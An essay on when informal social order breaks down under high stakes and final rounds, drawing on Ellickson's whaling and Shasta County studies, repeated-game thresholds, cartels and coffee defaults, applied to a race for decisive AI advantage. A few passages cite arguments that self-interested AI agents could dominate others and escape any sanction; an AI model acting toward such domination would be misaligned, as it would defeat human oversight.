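# When informal order fails: high stakes, last rounds and the race for a decisive AI advantage

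## Informal order and the two situations that are said to break it

Many groups have informal order, meaning that they keep rules no state enforces. Neighbours, traders and fishing crews work out who owes what to whom, and when somebody breaks the rules, the others gossip about the offender, refuse to deal with them or retaliate. Informal order is often cheap and quick, but people who depend on it, such as a merchant giving credit or an official wondering whether an industry can police itself, need to know when it will hold. Two situations look especially threatening. One is a dispute much larger than the group is used to, where a single act of cheating might gain a member more than years of good standing would. The other is when a relationship is about to end, so members expect no further dealings and have little left to lose.

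Both worries now come up about artificial intelligence. Suppose a few companies or states are racing for a decisive advantage, a lead in AI so large that nobody could later stop or punish whoever held it. The prize would be enormous, and the losers might never get a chance to retaliate.

### How a group keeps order by itself

Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century whalers had a working informal order. Whales often escaped after one crew had harpooned them, and a second crew might then make the kill, so captains needed a rule for who owned the whale. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, pieced the rules together from court reports, seamen's journals and *Moby-Dick*. British crews off Greenland, who hunted the slow and fairly docile right whale, treated a whale as theirs as long as a line held it to their boat, and once it broke free, anyone could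 take it. Americans hunted sperm whales, which swim faster, dive deeper and were more likely to snap the line. They tended to give the whale to whichever ship had harpooned it first, provided the crew kept up the chase.

As far as Ellickson could tell, no government or trade association made these rules. Captains enforced them on one another, and for more than a century American whalers managed without help from American courts. The whalers came from a few small ports, where people could hear about a man's misconduct at sea, and ships that met on the ocean often stopped for hours while their officers exchanged news and letters.

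Ellickson calls a group close-knit when its members have continuing relationships that give each of them enough power and information to keep the others in line. A captain can punish a theft only if he hears of it and can withhold something the thief wants. In *Order Without Law*, the 1991 book that grew out of the whaling study, Ellickson adds that power must be spread broadly among the members. The anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson, in *Beastly Neighbors*, her 1993 review of the book, doubts that the Californian ranchers and newcomers at its centre fit the description, because the ranchers had long-standing ties to county officials and the newcomers did not. Her objection is also useful in other cases, because calling an industry close-knit is much easier than establishing who belongs to it, who hears the gossip and who can act on it.

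An informal sanction is a penalty that other members of a group impose. *Norms in Law and Economics* (McAdams and Rasmusen, 2005) lists gossip, scolding, shunning, boycott, destruction of property and violence. People usually start with the mild ones. In Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, the economist David Friedman describes how the Californians Ellickson studied responded to a neighbour's straying cattle first with gossip, then by carting the animals far away, and in extreme cases by injuring them.

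McAdams and Rasmusen also discuss internal motives, above all guilt. People can feel guilty even if no one sees them break a rule, so guilt can restrain them even on the last day of their dealings, when they have no sanction left to fear. But if the gain from breaking a rule goes up and the guilt stays the same, McAdams and Rasmusen expect more people to break it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the standard model of the underlying problem at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, where defecting means breaking the shared rule for one's own gain. Suppose two whaling captains each have a whale on the line and a chance to steal the other's. If neither steals, each gets 3, in arbitrary units. If only one steals, the thief gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If both steal, they waste the day fighting over carcasses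 and each gets 1.

| | Second captain cooperates | Second captain defects |
|---|---|---|
| First captain cooperates | 3 each | First gets 0, second gets 5 |
| First captain defects | First gets 5, second gets 0 | 1 each |

Stealing gets a captain 5 instead of 3 if the other captain is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the other steals, so he does better by stealing either way. Two captains who care only about their own haul, and who will never meet or hear of each other again, will therefore both steal. Each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had been honest.

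Now suppose the captains meet season after season, and after a theft neither ever trusts the other again. The thief gains 2 extra once, then loses 2 at every later meeting, because each captain gets 1 instead of 3. One later meeting cancels the gain and every further one puts the thief behind, at least if he values next year's whales as much as this year's and does not know which meeting will be the last. Gossip makes the loss much larger. A thief who deals with ten captains a season, and loses the trust of all ten, loses 20 a season for a single gain of 2.

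Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each captain expects the other to steal every time, stealing every time is still the best reply. The same repeated game can settle into constant theft, steady cooperation or many mixtures of the two. We can work out from the payoffs whether an informal order could hold, but we have to observe a particular group to learn whether it has one.

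### Ellickson's hypothesis and where it stops

Ellickson also predicts which rules a group will develop. He proposes that members of a close-knit group usually develop wealth-maximizing norms for "the ordinary run of problems". A norm is wealth-maximizing if it keeps down members' combined losses from making and settling claims and from worthwhile work or exchange that does not happen. No fishery used a rule that gave a whale to whoever could pull it away. Such a rule would have been simple to apply, but crews would have hung back and let others do the dangerous part. Dividing every whale by the exact effort of each crew would have rewarded the work properly, but it would have started an argument after every hunt.

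The fit is good, but it may be too good, a risk that Ellickson concedes comes with explanations made after the fact. Yngvesson objects that lawsuits may have helped form the whalers' customs, since the fullest evidence of those customs comes from court records.

The phrase "the ordinary run of problems" matters most for anyone who wants to rely on the hypothesis. Ordinary problems can involve large sums. Court opinions of the period valued single whales at $2,350 and $3,000, when the average American family earned perhaps $600 to $800 a year, so captains were leaving alone prizes worth several years of a household's income. Presumably these disputes counted as ordinary because whales of that value came along all the time, and a captain with a good name could expect a share of many more. Ellickson's article gives no figure at which problems stop being ordinary. The sensible reading is that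 a problem is out of the ordinary when the amount a cheat can grab is large compared with what good standing would bring in later.

Whalers also never developed a norm against killing too many whales, though they faced the problem every season, and they hunted one fishery after another to exhaustion. Ellickson points out that setting a quota would have required scientific knowledge of whale breeding and a count of catches worldwide, which a formal organisation is better equipped to provide than a network of captains exchanging gossip. He also suspects that the New Englanders benefited from depleting the whales quickly, since outsiders might otherwise have moved in, and he warns that norms which enrich a group can harm everyone else more than they benefit the group.

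Friedman has a simpler explanation. Two captains benefit from agreeing on who owns a harpooned whale even if nobody else joins them, so the custom can start small and spread. A limit on the total catch works only if everyone follows it, so it never gets started. Restraint in a technological race looks more like the catch limit, at least where one competitor who keeps going can spoil the benefit for the others.

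The whaling study also gives some support to the worry about endings. American whalers went to court more often once their industry began to shrink, and Ellickson suggests that captains who saw their "last periods of play" coming may have decided to defect. He treats this as slight evidence and offers a second possible explanation.

### The case for a central power, and the reply

Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* during the English Civil War. He argued that without effective government, people live in a war "of every man, against every man" (quoted in *Cyber security and the Leviathan*, 2022). Constant fear of attack is enough to count as war, even without actual fighting. Hobbes's solution is a sovereign who protects people in exchange for their obedience.

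Several writers have applied the argument to AI. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) argues that Hobbes's picture of humans as rational, self-interested individuals of roughly equal ability fits artificial agents remarkably well. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects that many AI agents pursuing their own goals would by default end up in something like the state of nature. He proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which cooperating AIs, with human help, band together against any that try to dominate. Despite its name, this coalition is quite different from Hobbes's sovereign and has much in common with informal order. Hendrycks bases it on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of how human groups unite to hold down a would-be tyrant.

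In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the present world as semi-anarchic. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, and they have no dependable way to solve coordination problems with each other, "particularly in high-stakes situations" that touch on national security. Some actors would also destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, and the prospect of a bad reputation is unlikely to deter them. Bostrom argues that if technological progress ever makes devastation extremely likely under these conditions, only far stronger preventive policing and global governance could avert it. He leaves open whether technology will reach that point.

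The usual reply is that order does not need a sovereign. *Social Norms as a Substitute for Law*, an article in the *Albany Law Review*, points to abundant evidence that norms can produce complex cooperation without a central coercive authority, and cites Ellickson's ranchers. Econlib's *Is Leviathan Required for a Peaceful Order?* suggests that Hobbes overstated the natural tendency to war because his argument for a social contract depended on it. In a passage the essay quotes, Hobbes imagines an invader who has only another man's "single power" to fear. Someone who cheats in a close-knit group has the whole group to fear, so cheating is considerably riskier.

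A central power is also dangerous. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) see artificial general intelligence (AGI) pushing societies towards either a despotic state with vastly better surveillance or a state that has lost its authority to private actors with their own AGI. AGI is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

The ranchers and whalers had governments in the background, so it is less clear how much they prove against Hobbes. The legal scholar Barak Richman complains in *Norms and Law* that his colleagues confuse two mechanisms. In some trades, custom has force because everyone knows that credible legal rights back it, while in others shunning and similar penalties enforce it without that support. Yngvesson notes that Ellickson himself assumes some foundational rules from outside the group, legal or otherwise,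 that secure people's basic rights. That assumption is reasonable for a race between companies in one country, but rival states have no comparable guarantor above them.

A more serious objection to the reply accepts all of its evidence. Ranchers and whalers kept order over recurring problems, among people who expected to keep meeting. A race for a decisive advantage might combine the largest stakes anyone has seen with the end of the dealings that keep competitors honest, so informal order would fail when failure does the most harm. Hendrycks says his own Leviathan would be useless against one agent more powerful than the rest combined. Gossip, boycott and retaliation must be useless against such an agent too. So would a sovereign that the others tried to set up after the lead had opened, which gives anyone persuaded by the Hobbesian argument a reason to want the central power in place early.

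The argument depends on whether winning the race would give the winner a decisive advantage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists several possible outcomes once a company, country or coalition builds AGI. In one, little changes because progress runs into bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. The winner would then still have to deal with those competitors.

### What to ask before relying on it

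Someone who has to judge an informal arrangement, among whalers or AI developers, can put four questions to it in this order.

1. How large is the temptation? The thing to compare is the gain from one defection with the value of staying in good standing. If the 5 in the captains' game became 50 and nothing else changed, a theft would bring in 47 extra, and it would take 24 later meetings to make the thief regret it.

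2. Is an end in sight? In a final meeting the thief pockets the gain and loses no later cooperation, because there was not going to be any. Even a modest temptation may then be enough.

3. Can anyone still punish afterwards? A captain who sells his ship and retires to Nantucket has stopped whaling, but he still has neighbours. The holder of a decisive advantage might go on dealing with everybody for decades and have nothing to fear from any of them. A final dealing is a last round in the full sense only when no informal sanction can reach the defector.

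4. What could be added? Deposits, inspections, enforceable contracts and a central authority are all candidates, and the right choice depends on which of the earlier answers was bad. A bigger fine can offset a bigger temptation. It does nothing about a defector whom nobody will be strong enough to fine, so in that case the members have to take the security before the race is over.

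## Comparing the gain from cheating with the value of good standing

If next year's whales matter to a thief as much as this year's, it is enough to count the meetings it takes to make him regret a theft. But most people care less about next year, and they may doubt that next year's meeting will happen. We can account for both by giving later losses less weight.

Let g be the one-time gain from cheating, l the loss in each later round, and d the weight a member puts on the next round compared with the present one, somewhere between 0 and 1. A loss of l in the next round counts as d·l today, in the round after that as d²·l, and so on. Call the total S. Everything after the first term is the same series again, one round later and so multiplied by d. That gives S = d·l + d·S, or S = d·l/(1 − d). This total is the continuation value, meaning what a member expects to gain from staying in good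 standing in all later dealings. Someone who cares only about his own payoff keeps the rule if

g ≤ d·l / (1 − d)

Cases that satisfy the inequality lie in the self-enforcing range. *Why Hold-Ups Occur* (Klein 1996) applies the term to business partners and argues that one partner exploits the other when market conditions change enough to push their relationship outside the range.

For the captains, g is 5 − 3 = 2 and l is 3 − 1 = 2, so d must be at least 1/2. A captain who values next season at less than half of this one will steal. *Reputation and Repeated Games* (Rasmussen, 2006) gets the same threshold with payoffs of 5 each for cooperating, 10 for a lone cheat and 0 for everyone once trust is gone. The thresholds match because they depend only on the ratio of the gain to the later loss, and the two are equal in both cases.

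*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, reports a direct test of this kind of threshold. In the experiment, 390 students played prisoner's dilemmas for money, and in half the sessions the roll of a die decided whether a pair would play another round. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs. By the inequality, the first needs a d of about 0.54 and the second about 0.45. When the chance of another round was one half, between the two thresholds, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. Mutual cooperation was more common when the chance of another round was above the threshold, but even then most rounds did not end in it.

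Other experiments show the same pattern. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants. By their seventh repeated game, 49% of people opened by cooperating where the inequality allowed it, against 14% where it did not. One reason the first figure is not higher is that the inequality leaves out the risk that the other player will cheat from the start. A captain who is honest with a thief gets 0, but would get 1 by stealing too. If he thinks the other captain is equally likely to steal every time or to be honest until someone steals, d must be at least 0.6 for honesty to be worthwhile. Dal Bó and Fréchette found more cooperation in games that pass this stricter test, though some of those games still had little.

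### Stakes that are always high and stakes that suddenly rise

If every whale becomes ten times as valuable, the payoffs are 50, 30, 10 and 0, so a thief gains 20 once and loses 20 at each later meeting. The threshold for d is still 1/2, because the gain from theft and the value of good standing have both risen tenfold. We therefore cannot infer from the billions at stake in AI that informal order among developers must fail.

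Dal Bó and Fréchette found that scaling all the payoffs up or down had no statistically significant effect on behaviour in their pooled experiments. But the sums were small, and a student who cheated a cooperating partner in one of Dal Bó's games gained only 17.5 cents. The whalers respected one another's claims to even the most valuable whales, which is some evidence that the finding holds for larger amounts.

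A single unusually large dispute can make cheating worth more than good standing. With d = 0.9, the captains' future dealings are worth 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18, so they can resist a temptation up to nine times the usual gain of 2. If stealing one whale would gain the thief 20, and everyone expects ordinary whales afterwards, the dispute falls outside the self-enforcing range. If the thief's payoff rises from 5 to 50, the theft gains him 47, and a captain with d = 0.9 would never regret it, however long the dealings went on. He would need a d of about 0.96 to resist it.

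The value of good standing also depends on whether the stakes grow or shrink over time. If the stakes grow by 5% each season, the captains' future is worth about 34 instead of 18, because the growth partly offsets the discounting. If they shrink by 20% a season, it is worth only about 5. A member of a growing trade can therefore stay honest when an equally patient member of a declining one would cheat for the same gain.

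### Cartels in a boom

A cartel is a group of firms that keep prices high by agreement. Courts do not usually enforce such agreements, so the firms have to punish cheats themselves, typically with a price war. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argue that cartels are often hardest to hold together when demand is high.

Their longer working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), sets out the reasoning. Several identical firms see how strong demand is and then choose their prices simultaneously. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market, so with four firms it earns about four times its usual profit. The others respond by selling at cost from then on, which wipes out everyone's profit. The gain from cheating depends on demand today, while the loss depends on average demand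 in the future. If today's demand doesn't help predict future demand, a boom raises the gain without changing the loss.

Suppose each of the four firms normally earns 10 a year and d is 0.8. Undercutting gains a firm 30 and costs it 0.8 × 10/0.2 = 40, so the cartel holds. In a rare boom that would double profits, undercutting would gain 60, and the cost would still be about 40. Rotemberg and Saloner expect the cartel to respond by lowering its own price until cheating is no longer worthwhile. Here, each firm would earn about 13 instead of 20. The cartel can therefore survive a boom if it can lower its price, but it breaks down if the firms can only choose between the full cartel price and open competition.

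Rotemberg and Saloner find support in several industries. In the 1880s a railway cartel carried grain from Chicago to New York. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the years the railways shipped the most grain. Ice kept ships off the Great Lakes for unusually long in 1881 and 1885, and the 1884 harvest was large. American carmakers seem to have competed hard in the boom year of 1955 and colluded in the slower years just before and after. The real price of cement tended to fall when the economy grew faster.

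Later work is less favourable to Rotemberg and Saloner's theory. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-examined the railway cartel and tested their theory alongside an older one by Edward Green and Robert Porter, in which firms mistake an unseen fall in demand for cheating. His estimates gave some support to Green and Porter. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* studied American manufacturing and found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, although prices moved more strongly against the business cycle in industries with high profit margins, as Rotemberg and Saloner's theory predicts.

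One theoretical objection is that booms and recessions usually last a while, so demand today helps predict demand tomorrow. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* allows for this and concludes that a firm gains most from cheating in a boom, but that collusion is hardest in a recession, when a firm has little profit to lose by starting a price war. Rotemberg and Saloner acknowledge that if firms knew future demand would be high as well, the threat of losing those profits might deter them from cheating. Both sides could accept the same inequality, but they disagree about what firms expect to happen next.

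### A sudden price rise in the coffee trade

Coffee provides cleaner evidence because no single seller controls world prices. Blouin and Macchiavello, in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* (2019), studied 967 loans to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. A mill promises its coffee to a foreign buyer before the harvest, borrows against that promise and delivers months later. The contracts are formal, but courts and arbitrators typically do not enforce them when a mill defaults. Some contracts fix the price and others follow the world price. If the world price jumps, a mill with a fixed price can gain by selling to another buyer, while a mill whose price follows the market has no such temptation.

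When the world price rose 10% more than futures markets had predicted, defaults rose by almost 3 percentage points on fixed-price contracts but did not rise on the others. A mill might also default because higher coffee prices have raised its costs, so Blouin and Macchiavello looked at deliveries due after the harvest, when the mills had already paid their farmers. Fixed-price contracts due in the week after a sudden price rise were about 12 percentage points more likely to end in default than those due in the week before. They estimate that between 42% and 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic, meaning that the mill could have delivered but chose not to.

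Most mills still delivered. By the study's main measure, default of any kind affected less than a tenth of scheduled deliveries. We should expect this if good standing is worth a lot to some mills and little to others, because the same price rise would then make the gain from default exceed the value of good standing for only some of them.

### Patience and the chance of another round

The weight d is a member's patience multiplied by the chance that there will be any dealings next year. Patience is how much the member values a guaranteed payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. If a captain has a patience of 0.95 and sees a 50% chance each year that the dealings will end, d is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. That is just under the threshold of 1/2, so cooperation fails even on ordinary whales, although nobody knows when the dealings will end.

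| Yearly chance that dealings end | d, with patience 0.95 | Value of future dealings | Largest dispute they can withstand, as a multiple of the usual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 38 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.855 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Even a modest risk that the captains' dealings will end, 10% a year, reduces the largest temptation they can withstand from nineteen times the usual size to about six, though they can still settle ordinary disputes.

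These figures assume one meeting a year. If the captains met every month, with the same payoffs at each meeting, the same patience and the same 50% yearly risk, d would be about 0.94 from one meeting to the next and their future would be worth about 31. The rule is safer when the captains can expect more dealings before the end and when a thief starts to lose from a theft sooner.

Dal Bó varied the chance of another round in the experiment. Once the students had some practice, they cooperated about 9% of the time when the chance was zero, 27% when it was one half and 37% when it was three quarters.

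A constant chance that dealings will end is different from an uncertain end that must come before a fixed date. Rasmussen explains that with a constant chance the outlook never changes, so captains who have dealt with each other for ten years face the same future as on the first day. With a fixed final date, their longest possible future keeps shrinking, and they can reason backwards from that date.

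### The cap on informal sanctions

A group that can punish only by exclusion can do limited harm to any member. The worst the other captains can do is cut a thief off for good, and he then loses what he would have gained by staying, which is 18 at d = 0.9. If a theft brings in 20, angrier gossip will not deter him, because he gains more than the others can take away. If they would forgive him after three seasons, he stands to lose only about 4.9.

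A group can raise the cap by acting together. A thief who loses the trust of ten captains loses 180 instead of 18, provided all ten hear about the theft and none takes him back. But a large enough prize will still exceed 180.

Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, describes a study by Dean Karlan and colleagues of two shantytowns in Lima where friendships serve as security for loans. In their model, people can borrow no more than the value of the relationships they would lose by not repaying. A mutual friend can vouch for a borrower whom the lender does not know, but the weakest tie in the chain sets the limit. If the borrower's tie to the friend is worth 100 and the friend's tie to the lender is worth 40, the loan can be at most 40. The survey evidence agreed with some of the model's finer predictions, including the importance of the weakest tie.

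Exclusion also does less harm to someone who can come back under another name. As Wolitzky notes, a cheat on an online marketplace can often close one account and open another, so he can never end up worse off than a newcomer. He loses only the difference between an established trader's prospects and a newcomer's. If newcomers have to accept poor terms for a while, that difference grows and cheating becomes less attractive.

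A court or a threat of force can impose losses that don't depend on future trade. If F is the penalty a cheat can expect, the condition becomes g ≤ d·l/(1 − d) + F. For the theft that brings in 47, the loss of future dealings offsets 18 of the gain, so F must be at least 29. If the court catches only half of all thieves, the fine must be at least 58. Violence by other members can also add to F, which is one reason the ranchers' threat to injure straying cattle was taken seriously.

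Someone must also be willing to punish offenders. Wolitzky describes a model, developed with Daron Acemoglu, in which an enforcer can hurt offenders but each punishment leaves him worse off too. If all cooperation ends for good after the first offence, the enforcer has nothing left to gain by acting, so nobody needs to fear him. The group does better if it resumes cooperating once the enforcer has punished the offender and the offender has made amends. The enforcer then acts because he wants to keep the benefits of the others' cooperation. This result is theoretical and assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. It suggests that we should ask what the enforcer would lose by failing to punish, just as we ask what members would lose by cheating.

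Members can also reduce the temptation to cheat. Klein argues that businesses use courts and private sanctions together, and choose contract terms that let limited private sanctions deter more cheating. In the coffee trade, a price that follows the market removes the mill's reason to default when prices jump, but it also removes the mill's insurance against a fall in prices. Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that the median mill would produce 19.7% more if contracts were perfectly enforceable, so an arrangement can avoid open cheating and still reduce output.

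### Where the test can mislead

The inequality describes someone who cares only about his own payoff and calculates it correctly. Real people may cooperate more or less than it predicts. Some of Dal Bó's students cooperated when there was no second round, though it could only cost them money. *Facing the Grim Truth* had people play against robots and found that players made plain errors and that some had a persistent bias towards cooperation. Pride can work against cooperation. A captain who feels humiliated may spend more on revenge than the whale was worth, and one who thinks the customary division unfair may break the rule for a gain that would not otherwise tempt him.

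We could add guilt, pride and fairness to the inequality. But if we can only guess their size from what people did, we can make the test fit any behaviour, so it can't predict what people will do.

Mistaken accusations weaken the sanction even when everyone is selfish and calculates well. Suppose the other captains notice only seven thefts in ten, and in 5% of seasons they wrongly blame an honest man. Some thieves escape, and honest captains have less to protect because they may lose their good name anyway. With d = 0.9, a thief's expected loss drops from 18 to about 8. Rotemberg and Saloner point out that if firms cannot observe changes in demand, they may start punishing one another when nobody has cheated. People can also spread false gossip on purpose. Wolitzky cites evidence that eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 gave bad ratings to buyers who had complained about them, which gave other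 buyers a reason to keep quiet.

Talking beforehand can also change the outcome. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a different threshold for players who can talk before they choose, and finds that it helps predict cooperation in the laboratory. Two groups with identical payoffs may therefore behave differently because only one has been able to discuss what its members expect.

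The most practical difficulty is measurement. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that outside the laboratory it is hard to observe how patient people are or how likely they think their dealings are to continue. Blouin and Macchiavello had detailed loan files and audited accounts, but they still had to infer the value of a mill's relationships with its buyer and lender from a model of the mill's choices. They estimated it at 44% of the contract's value for the median contract and 158% on average, so a few relationships must have been worth far more than the rest.

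Small errors in d matter most when d is high. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles the value of the captains' future, from 18 to 38. Trying a low and a high guess is therefore safer than trusting a single estimate. A temptation of 5 is smaller than the value of the future under both guesses, and a temptation of 100 is larger under both. For a temptation of 30, whether the captains gain more by cheating depends on a difference in d that an outsider has little hope of measuring.

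## What close-knit groups do when a dispute is unusually large

Outsiders can seldom tell from numbers alone whether one big temptation is worth more than a member's good name, but they can look at what people did when large disputes arose. The best-known evidence comes from Ellickson's *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), a study of quarrels over stray livestock in Shasta County, northern California. Ellickson conducted 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners in the hills near Redding: eleven cattle ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of "ranchettes", small properties popular with retirees and people leaving the cities. The others included judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He also searched court files for lawsuits over stray animals.

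Ellickson chose Shasta County because the law on straying cattle varies within the county. In "closed range", a rancher must pay for any damage his cattle do on other people's land. In "open range", which covers most of the county, he generally owes nothing if they wander onto unfenced land by accident. Ellickson found that residents settled disputes the same way in both. Nearly everyone thought an owner was responsible for what his animals did, regardless of the law.

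The study is better evidence about small disputes than about large ones. Every landowner could remember somebody else's animals getting onto their land, but the animals only occasionally did serious damage, so any conclusion about large losses rests on a handful of cases. Ellickson did not pick the landowners at random, and he suspected that a few had made their own conduct sound better than it was.

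### From absorbed losses to lawsuits

Victims usually put up with small losses, because deer ate their grass every winter and most people owned a dog or a cow that might stray onto a neighbour's land. A rancher who found a neighbour's animal in his herd often fed it for weeks or months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and almost never sent a bill.

David Friedman writes in Reason that when animals did more serious damage, their owner was expected to make up for it, for instance by helping to replant a vegetable plot. Paying money for damage was awkward. One rancher, whom Ellickson calls Kevin O'Hara, had to work hard to make a neighbour accept payment for a corn crop worth less than $100. When another rancher paid for trespass damage decades earlier, other cattlemen told him off for setting a bad precedent.

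Neighbours could leave debts unpaid for a long time because they dealt with one another over so many things, including water, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department. Someone who owed a neighbour for trampled grass might be owed something for help with a fence. Larry Brennan, a ranchette owner, lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to cattle belonging to Frank Ellis, who ran the largest ranching operation in the area. Ellis offered him some hay from his barn. Brennan declined, partly because he felt he should not have stacked his hay in the open, and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt, which he thought would give him some hold over Ellis in future.

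Some owners neither controlled their animals nor settled their debts. Ellickson lists four responses to them, in rising order of seriousness:

1. retaliating without outside help, which could mean anything from gossip to killing an animal;
2. complaining to county officials;
3. asking the owner for money, without a lawyer;
4. making a formal legal claim.

The ladder ranks responses by how far a victim has moved from settling the matter between neighbours. Shooting a cow therefore comes lower than telephoning the county, and a victim could do a good deal of harm without leaving the first rung. Residents disliked lawsuits so much that in most years nobody in the county filed one over trespassing livestock.

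Ranchette owners made most of the complaints to officials. The county's animal control officer would call the cattle's owner and might mention impounding the animals or prosecuting him, although the county almost never did either. Ranchers were more afraid of the elected county supervisors, who could turn open range into closed range. John Woodbury, a farmer whose alfalfa field cattle invaded almost every week in 1973, called his supervisor dozens of times and never asked the ranchers for money. The county closed 56 square miles of range that year. Woodbury's losses were heavy and repeated, and he went outside the informal order by getting the law changed, which would not appear in a count of lawsuits.

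### Large losses, insurers and strangers

Ellickson reports that victims of unusually large losses were more likely to claim money. This makes sense if a big enough loss matters more to the victim than staying on good terms with the neighbour. But he does not compare the losses of people who claimed with those of people who did not, and most of his evidence comes from insurance adjusters recalling their work.

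The adjusters came from the two companies most likely to cover this kind of damage, which together seem to have received fewer than ten trespass claims a year from the whole county. In the typical case, a ranchette family's horse had escaped and trampled a neighbour's shrubs, a small loss. Homeowners and ranchette owners brought two or three claims a year against ranchers. An adjuster at the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall a rancher making a claim for trespass damage in twenty years.

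In *Order without Lawyers*, Brigham (1993) points out that the insurance claims usually involved newcomers. He suggests that newcomers may have turned to officials simply because they had grown up in places where officials settle disputes. If so, they might have claimed for a small loss as readily as for a large one.

Insurance also makes a claim less likely to damage a friendship, because the victim gets paid and the owner of the animal pays little or nothing himself. A loss that would hurt one household is routine for a company with many customers. Two of the four adjusters implied that they would settle a claim without finding out whether the trespass happened in open or closed range. So an insurance claim is weaker evidence that informal order has failed than a lawsuit is.

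Highway collisions between cars and cattle can involve both large losses and strangers. A crash can kill the driver as well as the animal, and the driver and the rancher may never have met before and may never meet again. Strangers have no past favours to set against the damage, and gossip in the foothills will not bother a driver who lives elsewhere.

Ranchers who put up with a neighbour's cattle did sometimes sue over collisions. Yngvesson points to Bob Moquet and his brother, two ranchers who filed numerous small-claims suits against motorists who had killed their livestock. Other ranchers disapproved of going to court, but these suits seemed less out of place because the defendants were truckers from outside the community. Each claim was small enough for a small-claims court, so the truckers being outsiders explains the suits better than the size of the losses does. The brothers may also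 have wanted to find out whether a new judge was sympathetic to ranchers who let their cattle roam.

### The two disputes that reached lawyers

Ellickson found only two trespass victims in his study area who had gone to a lawyer. One of them, Tom Hailey, discovered Curtis McCall's cattle on his land in about 1978. McCall acted as if they had strayed there, but Hailey later found a block of salt that someone had put out for them and concluded that McCall was lying. A lawyer advised Hailey to ask for compensation, and the two men agreed on a small payment. Hailey's family had owned the land for three generations, but he spent much of his time elsewhere and people thought him a recluse. McCall had recently moved to the county, and the Haileys disparagingly called him a "Texan".

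The other dispute was between Ellis and Doug Heinz, who had moved to a ranchette in 1978. After Ellis's cattle broke through his fence several times, Heinz seized three of them and kept them for three months without telling Ellis. By Heinz's account, Ellis promised to pay for their feed, got the animals back, then refused to pay and called him "boy" whenever he raised the subject. Heinz sued for $750. Ellis countersued for $1,500 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, accusing Heinz of shooting two other cows, which Heinz denied. They settled in December 1981, and Ellis's insurer paid $300 in damages and $100 towards Heinz's lawyer.

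Ellis's behaviour explains why Heinz went to a lawyer and Brennan did not more plausibly than the size of their losses does. Brennan lost his hay to Ellis's cattle, and Heinz settled for about what that hay was worth. But Ellis offered to replace Brennan's hay, whereas he broke a promise to Heinz and then insulted him. Hailey also thought he had caught his neighbour in a lie. Brigham concludes that disputes reached lawyers when feelings were strong and one side suspected the other of bad faith.

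A quarrel can also grow because informal order has already failed. Heinz's claim for $750 brought a counterclaim about fifteen times as large. While the suits were pending, he began a campaign to close 96 square miles of range, which would have affected every rancher in the area. The dispute had started with three cows and an unpaid feed bill, but anyone who came across it at that stage would have thought the stakes enormous and might have blamed the breakdown on their size.

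Other residents called the four men "odd ducks" and "bad apples", and Ellickson also thinks they had not absorbed the local norms. He may be right, but Yngvesson warns against taking the ranchers' word for it. If people count as outsiders because they sue, the claim that insiders never sue is true by definition. To test it, we would need to know how well integrated the men were before the dispute. Hailey's family had been in the county for three generations, which suggests he was well integrated, but Heinz had only recently arrived.

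Yngvesson also offers a simpler explanation for the lack of lawsuits, which is that most trespass claims were worth too little to justify a filing fee and a lawyer's time. If so, equally neighbourly people would have sued more often over larger losses. Friedman, in Reason, emphasises that good neighbours almost never went to court even under severe provocation. Two cases cannot settle which explanation is right. We would need both large disputes between well-integrated neighbours and small ones between strangers to separate the effect of large stakes from that of social distance, and Shasta County had hardly any large disputes between well-integrated neighbours.

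### Violence inside the order

Six landowners told Ellickson, unprompted, that they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal if it came back. They seemed to him as civilised as anybody else. He learned the identity of two people who had shot cattle, and another landowner told him about running an uncooperative neighbour's steer into a fence. One rancher had told a law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate a bull that kept trespassing. The official replied that he would have "deaf ears", and the rancher said he then castrated the bull.

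Killing trespassing livestock is a crime in California, but victims of repeated trespasses felt justified in doing it, especially if they had given a warning. Ellickson could not tell how often people carried out their threats, but he counts fear of physical retaliation among the main incentives for order. One rancher who let his cattle roam said he responded to complaints because he was afraid ranchette owners would poison or shoot the animals.

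Shasta County residents could destroy an offender's property as well as exclude him, so their order could withstand larger temptations than goodwill and gossip alone would allow. This makes the ranchers weaker evidence that an industry can police itself, because its members may have no way to impose a loss on one another as serious as the killing of a bull.

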